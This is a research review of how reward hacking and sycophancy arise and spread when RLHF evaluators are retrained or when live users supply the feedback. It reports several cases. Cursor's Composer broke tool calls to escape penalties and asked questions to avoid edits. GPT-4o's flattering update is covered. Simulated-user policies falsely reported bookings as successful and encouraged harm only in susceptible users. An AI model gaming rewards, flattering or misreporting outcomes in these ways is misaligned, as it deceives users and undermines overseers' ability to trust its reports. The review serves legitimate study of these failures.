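| Policy 1 | 80 | 40 | 78 | 50 |
| Policy 2 | 45 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Policy 3 | 79 | 42 | 80 | 50 |

Every score on the diagonal is 80. The evidence of rotation is in the top row, where policy 1's score falls to 40 under reward model 2 and rises back to 78 under reward model 3. Reward model 3 has lost something reward model 2 had learned, and policy 3 has gone back to policy 1's tactic. Keeping the old judgments in the training data, or scoring policy 3 with reward model 2 as well, would help.

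**A tactic that no reward model catches**

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 70 | 68 | 69 | 48 |
| Policy 2 | 78 | 77 | 78 | 43 |
| Policy 3 | 85 | 84 | 86 | 37 |

The three reward models agree almost perfectly, and all show improvement. Only the outside judge shows the decline. We would expect this pattern if the policy invented web addresses and no rater opened the links. An outside judge that also left the links unopened would miss the decline, and the table would appear to show steady progress.

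*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows why such a column is useful. A policy trained on medical questions with a weak grader peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, an independent benchmark, after 200 steps, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger grader was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

Filling in the table requires no new training and no list of tactics to look for, but it has limits. Olsson and colleagues point out that the judge in their matches evaluates one sample at a time, so a generator that repeats a few good samples can do well. Policies that lose variety during training would benefit in the same way. Every cell must also use the same prompts. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar table for one model that searches for evidence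 and another that answers from it. Accuracy appeared to fall with later search models, mainly because it was measured only on questions where the search had succeeded, and later models had succeeded on harder questions.

### Nine rounds of attack and defense in Go

KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained an adversary that beat it in 97 percent of games, although the adversary is otherwise so weak that amateurs beat it. The adversary uses the cyclic attack, in which it leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack works because KataGo misjudges how safe such groups are.

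Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried to train this weakness away. In each of nine rounds, they first trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the new KataGo until the adversary won most games or used up its computing budget.

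They also played every adversary against every version of KataGo. When KataGo used at least modest lookahead, each version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier adversaries. The contest therefore did not cycle, probably because KataGo's training data still included games from every earlier round. The adversaries also improved and generally beat all earlier versions of KataGo. The last adversary beat the last KataGo in up to 90 percent of games, and in 42 percent even when KataGo examined about 65,000 continuations per move. The adversary's total training had used 26 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

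All nine adversaries used cyclic attacks, which varied in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These variations matter little to a human. An amateur can defeat nearly all such attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring is captured. KataGo learned to handle each version it faced but did not learn this general defense.

In a table that scores each policy with each reward model, this pattern would look like steady progress. Later policies would score well with every reward model, and later reward models would give earlier policies lower scores. Only a column of flat scores from an outside measure would show that the policies were finding new versions of a tactic instead of giving better answers.

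One attacker's failure can also make its target look more robust than it is. Three of the nine adversaries did badly against the KataGo versions they had trained against, but the final adversary beat all three versions. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Likewise, a reward model may have exploitable errors even if a policy fails to exploit them in one run.

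Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defense, which limited the number of rounds. But a fresh adversary, trained without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81 percent of games against the final version with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that version. When KataGo considered eight times as many continuations, 4,096 per move, the fresh adversary won only 4 percent, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

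The adversaries found more than one kind of attack. KataGo's developer had separately added cyclic positions to the program's public training. Against a version from December 2023, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary from an early checkpoint that did not yet use the cyclic attack. It won 91 percent of games with a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The developer added examples of the gift attack and of a newer cyclic attack to the training data, but another cyclic variant won 56 percent of games against the version from May 2024. Starting from a successful attack puts little pressure on an adversary to find a different kind, so nine rounds of cyclic attacks may partly reflect where each adversary started.

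### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are closer to language model training. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model (the prover) wrote solutions, and a smaller one (the verifier) estimated whether they were correct. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role.

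Both models restarted from the same weights each round, and only the verifier's training data changed. That data contained equal shares of solutions from the original prover and from each earlier round's prover, and the total number of solutions stayed constant.

Over five rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. After the first round, verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining computation withstood every attack for at least 8,000 steps. Verifiers with a thousandth remained exploitable until the last round. The verifiers also became better at picking a correct solution from equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Verifiers another ten times smaller made training unstable, and those as large as the prover gained no robustness, perhaps because a prover of equal size can predict the verifier's mistakes.

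The sneaky prover's early errors included obvious non sequiturs, while later ones might be a single wrong step in an otherwise sound solution. In a pilot study, people with a minute per solution became worse at spotting them. The pilot is weak evidence because its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. In a better-designed study, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds.

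One reward scheme didn't produce steady gains. It gave the prover a fixed penalty whenever a solution's correctness didn't match the prover's role, and the verifier's score otherwise. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only in round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the mistakes. A small classifier could tell the roles apart throughout training.

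A version without roles, called "iterative Goodharting", closely resembles iterated feedback training. The prover maximised the verifier's score until fewer than a fifth of its solutions were correct. The verifier then trained on correct and incorrect solutions from throughout that run, mixed with earlier data. Overoptimisation generally began later in each new round, though verifiers of one size got worse in some rounds. Some verifiers eventually lasted all 8,000 steps. The gains only sometimes carried over to other kinds of attack, and the pilot study found no significant improvement in people's ability to judge the solutions.

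### Follow-ups from 2026

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this by first training a solver, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. The translator's accuracy was 56.9 percent, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver and 22.3 percent for their version of the older method. The sneaky translator needed more steps in the second round than in the first, but two rounds are too few to show a cycle.

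Other experiments compare updated verifiers with frozen ones. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), a frozen verifier's error rate rose as the generator improved, while an updated verifier's fell. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) tests verifiers against a search that tries 16 changes to a program at each step and keeps the one with the highest score. Against a frozen verifier, the search got stuck within about 15 steps, at a true quality of 0.178. Correcting the verifier against true results each round raised this to 0.297, and quality was still rising when the test ended at step 250. The corrected verifier underrated the programs by 0.101 on average, whereas the frozen one had overrated them by 0.037. With a fully reliable verifier, the search reached 0.869, so correcting the verifier closed only a small part of the gap.

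Training a solver and a verifier together can also fail without any contest. *V1* (2026) describes two such collapses. In one, the verifier gave every solution a safe score of about 0.5, which the researchers prevented by rewarding the verifier only for scores within 0.2 of the truth. In the other, the solver began to write empty solutions. The verifier earned a high reward for correctly rejecting these easy cases, so its objective did not discourage the collapse.

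### What carries over to feedback training

Catastrophic forgetting should also affect reward models, because it results from training a network on changing data, whether or not the two sides are opponents. This is a reason to keep old judgments, besides having more data. But the Go results suggest that old judgments may keep a tactic from returning in its old form without teaching the reward model to recognise the next version.

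The pressure that makes GANs cycle should be weaker in feedback training. A discriminator is trained to reject whatever the generator currently produces, even if it is excellent, so the generator has to keep changing its output until it matches the real data. A reward model isn't trained to mark down answers that raters like, so the policy may cycle through tactics they dislike while keeping the ones they like. The Go adversaries also had no equivalent of the KL penalty, so they could become very bad at ordinary Go as long as they beat KataGo.

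These contests differ most from training on human feedback in how reliable their labels are. Every image from a generator is fake by definition, the rules of Go determine the winner, and the mathematics problems had known answers, so each retraining gave the judge correct information about the newest tactic. Human raters can't always provide that. If people with 45 seconds per solution had supplied the labels in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, they would have marked some solutions with subtle errors from later rounds as correct, and the verifier would have trained on those labels.

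## Which rater-directed behavior survives retraining?

When raters reward a tactic by mistake, they repeat the mistake in each new round of labels. How far the tactic spreads also depends on which reference policy developers use for the KL penalty.

### How a mistaken preference spreads

Suppose raters judge each answer by its quality plus a bonus b if it uses some tactic, such as complimenting the user. With b = 1, they prefer a complimentary answer to an equally good plain one 73 percent of the time. Given enough comparisons, a flexible reward model converges to

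score = quality + b if the answer uses the tactic

apart from a constant for each prompt. It converges to the same scores whichever policy wrote the answers, provided that the comparisons include answers with and without the tactic. Fresh labels therefore reproduce the bonus.

With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal optimiser changes the odds of a tactic that has no effect on quality to

new odds = reference odds × e^(b/τ)

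Suppose the reference policy uses the tactic in 10 percent of answers (odds of 1/9) and τ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises the tactic's rate to 45 percent. If the reference policy is fixed, the rate stays at 45 percent no matter how often developers retrain the evaluator, because every round combines the same scores with the same reference.

If each round's final policy becomes the next round's reference, each round multiplies the odds of the behavior by 7.4. Its rate is 45 percent after one round, 86 percent after two and 98 percent after three. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the penalty, although the penalty within each round looks unchanged.

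The table repeats the calculation for other tactics, with b = 1 and τ = 0.5 throughout.

| Tactic | Rate in the original policy | Fixed reference, any round | Moving reference, round 3 | Moving reference, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on quality | 10% | 45% | 98% | over 99% |
| No effect on quality, rare at first | 0.1% | 0.7% | 29% | 96% |
| Lowers quality by 0.5 | 10% | 23% | 69% | 94% |
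| Lowers quality by 1.5 | 10% | 4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

A tactic spreads whenever the bonus raters give it is larger than the loss in quality it causes, so harmful tactics can spread too. The rare tactic would be easy to miss after the first round, when it appears in fewer than one answer in a hundred.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This change is a penalty on answers that endorse the user's false belief. For the tactic in the first row, the equivalent penalty is 1, which cancels the bonus and keeps the rate at 10 percent with either kind of reference. The method needs a detector that recognizes the tactic, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training.

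In practice, training may stop short of the ideal solution. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared trained policies with that ideal for a known reward that favored positive text. The policies fell well short after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

The bonus may also vary with the rater's state during labeling, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for such biases. With a moving reference, the log-odds of the tactic change by b/τ in each round, so steady biases add up, while biases that switch direction between rounds partly cancel.

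### Summaries that copied their source

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also ran an early experiment with frequent retraining on human labels. They trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. During policy training they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far. They kept the original model as the reference for the KL penalty throughout.

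After 60,000 labels, the policies mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news. Labelers preferred the policies' summaries to ones written by people in 96 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 84 percent for news. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the policies' summaries in 55 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 60 percent for news.

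Copying had an advantage, because a copied sentence is usually true to its source. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a policy trained only to imitate human summaries. They had instructed labelers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying.

Labelers also preferred copying to the human summaries, which accuracy doesn't explain. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labelers were checking for copying itself, which is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is correct. If so, new labels could not have discouraged copying, because they came from people using the same shortcut. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

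Continuous retraining also made the problem harder to catch, because labels went into training soon after they arrived. By the time quality checks identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's work. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* summarizes a follow-up for which OpenAI hired a few contractors on flat hourly pay. Hourly pay gives labelers less reason to rely on quick checks.

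Copying fell when reinforcement learning started from the policy that imitated human summaries. The resulting policy copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time for Reddit and 30 percent for news. This fits the formula, in which a tactic that is rarer in the reference policy ends up rarer after training. But labelers still preferred the policy that copied more, in 80 percent of comparisons for Reddit and 74 percent for news, so the incentive to copy remained.

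### A keyword that raters did not want

Raters can also reinforce a tactic they dislike if it usually comes with something they like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy that pairs the two by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to give two kinds of answer to prompts containing the words "can you". Roughly half the answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject. The others did not mention "AI" and told the user to do something harmful.

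GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The researchers then paired the top-ranked answer to each prompt with the bottom-ranked one. Only the top-ranked answer contained the keyword in 41 percent of pairs, and only the bottom-ranked answer did in 0.12 percent. When 20 people did the same task on 1,000 prompts, the figures were 36 and 1.3 percent.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79 percent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the keyword 77 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19 percent to nearly 100 percent.

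Here the reward model is wrong about what raters prefer, which new labels should be able to correct. For that, raters would need to compare good answers that have the keyword with good answers that don't. But in this kind of training raters see answers written by the policy, and the policy rarely wrote good answers without the keyword.

An accurate reward model would not have solved the problem either. The researchers tried four public reward models, all of which preferred answers without the keyword when the content was similar. Best-of-n selection with these models still made the keyword more common, because the policy's good answers contained it. Selection no longer had this effect when the researchers built a policy whose answers were about equally good with or without the keyword.

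Training against the flawed reward model also raised the keyword's rate in ordinary policies that had no link between the keyword and quality, from 10 to 21 percent in one policy and from 11 to 15 percent in another. These increases are much smaller than the original policy's rise to nearly 100 percent, so most of that rise probably depended on the link built into that policy.

### Five rounds of retraining on the keyword

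Hahm and colleagues then retrained the reward model over several rounds. In each round after the first, the best policy from the previous round answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers. As in Wolf and colleagues' most reliable setup, the researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons and the earlier ones, then restarted policy training from the initial policy.

The keyword spread about as quickly in rounds 2 and 3 as in round 1. It spread more slowly in round 4 and mostly stopped spreading in round 5, when quality also improved more slowly. The published percentages imply roughly the following numbers of comparisons.

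| Round | All comparisons | Keyword answer beat one without it | Share of all comparisons | Both answers had the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,120 | 2,110 | 41% | 160 |
| 2 | 7,680 | 2,190 | 29% | 2,640 |
| 3 | 10,240 | 2,300 | 22% | 5,090 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 2,340 | 18% | 7,600 |
| 5 | 15,360 | 2,590 | 17% | 9,910 |

The number of comparisons that favored the keyword never fell, but their share did, because the policy that wrote the new answers used the keyword nearly every time. Comparing two answers that both contain the keyword gives no direct evidence about it. In every round, fewer than ten comparisons went against the keyword, so retraining diluted the misleading evidence but added little evidence against it.

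Hahm and colleagues attribute the slower spread to this falling share. Quality was lower because nearly all of the starting policy's good answers contained the keyword, so a reward model that favored the keyword less had few other good answers to reinforce.

The suppression may not last. About 250 of the 2,560 comparisons added for round 5 favored the keyword, up from about 40 in the previous batch. The policy had begun to leave the keyword out more often, so raters again saw pairs in which only one answer contained it, and they almost always preferred that answer. More rounds could rebuild the evidence that made the keyword spread, but the experiment stopped at five.

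Three reward models designed to resist misleading features showed a similar tradeoff between limiting the keyword and improving the policy. With two of them, the keyword's rate peaked at 59 and 67 percent, but the trained policies beat the initial one in only 64 and 70 percent of comparisons. With the third, the rate reached 100 percent, and the trained policy won over 90 percent of comparisons.

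The researchers created the link between keyword and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. Their policy was also extreme, since its answers without the keyword were often harmful. When the quality gap was smaller, best-of-16 selection still raised the keyword's rate from 11 to 33 percent. As a possible natural example, they cite an earlier finding that reward models trained to favor truthful statements can show political bias.

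### Does training make wrong answers more convincing?

A rater who has time can see that a summary copies its source. A well-argued wrong answer is harder to detect, and training the policy might make it harder still. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a single round of training. The policies either answered questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

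| Task and training score | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41% | 65% | +6 points |
| Stories, general reward model | 47% | 70% | +9 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% | +14 points |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The judges spent slightly longer on each program after training and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Some incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote, even though the policy had never trained on those tests. If developers had used these judgments to retrain the evaluator on the story task, about two thirds of the wrong answers in the new data would have been labeled correct.

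In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with this experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward models never saw the stories. Neither the policy nor the reward models had much chance of learning to favor correct answers, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high score.

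They reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both sides the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose with it. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, although they found that the code had also truncated about 30 percent of the programming problems.

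Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argued that many training systems cut off long inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a rater with no time to read it. This argument reasonably defends the reward model's limits but is weaker for the policy, because a deployed assistant would normally have the document it was answering questions about.

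Together, the two results suggest that the evaluator's access to the facts matters more than the number of rounds. When the evaluator could check answers against the story, answering correctly was an effective way to raise the score. More labels from people who can't check the answers would not provide that incentive.

### Do raters learn to spot the tactics?

The calculations so far assume that raters never change. But raters who see the same trick many times may start to notice it, which would shrink b.

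Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that raters improve with practice. Their raters checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Working alone, they were right 75 percent of the time on average, compared with 88 percent for an AI checker with a search engine. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of several raters was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the AI.

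The researchers then gave raters different kinds of AI help on these difficult sentences. Search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. Combining these assisted ratings with the AI's ratings on the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91 percent. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made raters rely too much on the AI. As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate. Assistance that works for new raters may therefore need replacing later.

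Other studies found that people tend to accept an AI's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's suggestions on 122 questions it was unsure about. They adopted correct suggestions 77 percent of the time and incorrect ones 61 percent of the time. The suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points on questions the model got right but had no statistically significant effect on those it got wrong.

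Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. Reading arguments for both possible answers helped participants when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, participants searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

None of these studies trained a policy against raters who were still learning. Results from practice on a fixed set of errors could overstate how well raters keep up with a policy whose errors change. In Kirchner and colleagues' small pilot, people became worse at spotting mistakes as the prover's wrong solutions became subtler.

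Even if raters learn to discount compliments, the policy may keep using them. Suppose the bonus raters give compliments starts at 1 and halves every round, and the other numbers stay the same. The pooled column assumes equal numbers of comparisons from each round.

| Round | Raters' bonus | Fixed reference, latest-round data | Fixed reference, pooled data | Moving reference, latest-round data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
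| 1 | 1 | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 33% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 15% | 26% | 79% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 12% | 22% | 83% |

With a fixed reference, the rate falls back towards 10 percent as the raters improve. Pooling slows the fall because the reward model still learns from the raters' old mistakes. With a moving reference, the tactic keeps spreading until it levels off at 86 percent. By then the raters are neutral about compliments, so their judgments don't push the policy to stop. Raters would have to mark compliments down to reverse the spread.

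The best use of old data depends on why a tactic scored well. Judgments against rambling are worth keeping because they help prevent it from returning, but judgments made before raters learned to recognize a trick are better relabeled or discarded.

### What retraining removes, delays and entrenches

Retraining tends to remove tactics that raters dislike, most clearly rambling, as long as raters regularly compare answers that use the tactic with similar answers that don't. With a fixed reference, such a tactic falls to a low rate but doesn't disappear, as in the last row of the first table. A moving reference pushes it much closer to zero. But a moving reference lets raters' mistakes build up across rounds as well as their correct judgments, so developers need to consider both effects when choosing the reference policy.

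For tactics like the keyword, retraining may only delay the spread. Raters would reject the tactic if they could judge it separately, but they can't do so from the policy's answers. Developers could fix this by having raters compare pairs of answers written or edited to differ only in the tactic. Hahm and colleagues used such pairs to test their judge and reward models, but did not add them to the training data.

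Retraining entrenches tactics that raters reward even in those matched comparisons, such as copied sentences, compliments or invented sources that nobody looks up. These tactics can spread to nearly every answer if the reference moves, whereas a fixed reference limits how common they become. To find them, developers could show the same matched pairs to people who have more time and the means to check facts. If those people reverse the ordinary raters' choice, more ordinary labels will only reinforce the reward model's mistake.

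## What happens when live users supply the feedback?

When live users supply the feedback, developers decide which user ratings and actions count and how many points each is worth. The evaluator therefore consists of the users' behavior and the developers' scoring rules, which makes developers a third party that adapts, along with the policy and the users. The policy may change every few hours, users get used to it at their own pace, and developers rewrite the scoring rules when they notice a problem.

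### How reactions become rewards

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, used live reactions to train Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns on average

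0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the policy does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25 percent. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next step took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities stayed the same, accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent. The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

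A written reply carries more information than a keystroke. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, receives "YES, water is wet", and complains. The researchers show the complaint to the same model and recompute the probability of each word in its original answer. Each word's reward is

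log(probability given the complaint / probability without it)

The superfluous words become less likely and get a negative reward. Training on 14,000 logged conversations raised the win rate of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, from 49.3 to 51.9 percent on a chat benchmark. The logs came from other models, so this result doesn't test a live feedback loop. Under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the user's hidden preferences, so a user who welcomed a flattering falsehood would reinforce it.

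### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of Meta's chatbot leave on about 0.1 percent of messages. The model estimates the chance that a message will get one. The researchers trained policies on a mix of this estimate and separate scores for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions on live users.

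| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily optimised policy sometimes said goodbye on every turn. This looks like a reward model error, since the model gave goodbyes high scores even though they signalled the end of a chat rather than something users liked. New reactions to unwanted goodbyes could correct the error, but Han and colleagues didn't report a second round. They limited the problem by adjusting the reward's weight.

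Their reward model had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often live users gave hearts. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the test couldn't reveal errors that appear only under optimisation.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor also uses live feedback to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the procedure in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026). Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from sessions with the current checkpoint, or saved version, and converts users' reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current policy's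 behavior and so reduces the risk of overoptimization.

In an A/B test, which compares versions on different groups of users, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent and response delays by 10.3 percent. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures probably resemble the rewards used in training, so they are weak evidence that the code improved in ways users can't see.

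Jackson and colleagues describe two exploits. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs:

1. Cursor's data pipeline discarded any example with an invalid tool call.
2. On hard tasks, valid attempts often failed and earned a negative reward.
3. An attempt with a broken call escaped that negative reward.
4. Training therefore made broken calls more common on tasks where Composer was likely to fail.

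Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls deliberately, but simple gradient updates could produce the same pattern. Suppose valid attempts at a hard task earn −0.6 on average. Attempts with broken calls are discarded, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, as if they had earned 0. Each update lowers the probability of valid attempts, which raises the probability of broken ones. On an easy task where valid attempts average +0.6, broken calls become rarer instead. Cursor fixed the rule by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the hard-task example, this works as long as a broken call scores below −0.6.

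In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could lose points but a question could not. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the incentive to ask instead of editing never reversed, and the editing rate began to fall steeply. Developers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues don't say what they changed or why the original function had this flaw.

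One rule that would have this effect scores each edit relative to the average edit and gives every question 0. If edits' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, those below the 50 percent average lose points, so training replaces them with questions. The remaining edits average 75 percent, so those between 50 and 75 percent now lose points. This continues until hardly any edits are left. In the simplified Tab reward, by contrast, the threshold stays at 25 percent however selective the model becomes.

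### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to sustain. They reason that only the score can expose a cheat in a simulated task, whereas real users want working code, so each exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". This claim comes from Cursor, which sells the product, and the company's two examples support only part of it. In both, the fault lay in how Cursor converted users' reactions into rewards. A user annoyed by a broken tool call, for instance, couldn't lower the score because the pipeline discarded the interaction. Both exploits ended when developers changed the rules.

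The examples also can't include exploits that nobody noticed. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security flaw that takes months to discover will count as a success in the meantime.

Simulated training has its own problems. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and try tricks there. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) gives examples from simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild deleted features. In one, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring, so detection in simulation also depended on more than the score.

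Live training can't replace simulation entirely. Cassano points out that users won't give feedback on a model too poor to use. He also expects the interval between updates to grow as Composer takes on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on those tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

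On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the only cause.

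OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response.

The company's A/B tests use thumbs ratings as one of their measures, so this test partly repeated the training signal. Such a test can show that a reward model predicts ratings badly, but not that users are rating flattery too highly, which is the kind of shared bias that fresh labels reproduce.

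By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had seen that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer early versions to volunteers, and block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. Most of these changes don't depend on users learning to rate flattery lower.

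### Manipulation aimed at a few users

An earlier experiment with simulated users had produced more extreme behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations with the current policy, which then trained on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs neither paired comparisons nor a separate reward model.

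Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. When a booking tool failed, the policy told users that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings. In simulated therapy, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal.

The researchers then changed the therapy simulation so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background descriptions contained clues to which users these were, and the policy learned to encourage harm with them while behaving normally with the rest. Suppose encouragement gains 1 point with the susceptible 2 percent and loses 1 point with everyone else. Using it on everyone lowers the average score by 0.96, so training would discourage it. Using it only on susceptible users raises the average by 0.02. The majority's disapproval therefore offers little protection once the policy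 can tell users apart. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

Filtering the training data helped in some cases. A GPT-4o-mini judge removed conversations it flagged as harmful. In the booking task, this stopped the policy from falsely telling users that their bookings had succeeded, but the policy began talking users out of booking instead, for instance by questioning whether they should travel given the weather. In the therapy task, the policy still learned clearly harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the judge did not remove. Adding safety data improved benchmark scores but reduced the harm only slightly, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training set.

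The experiment shows what such feedback can teach a policy, but it doesn't measure how often real users give it. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward harm, and these users didn't become warier from round to round. The researchers argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give ratings like these.

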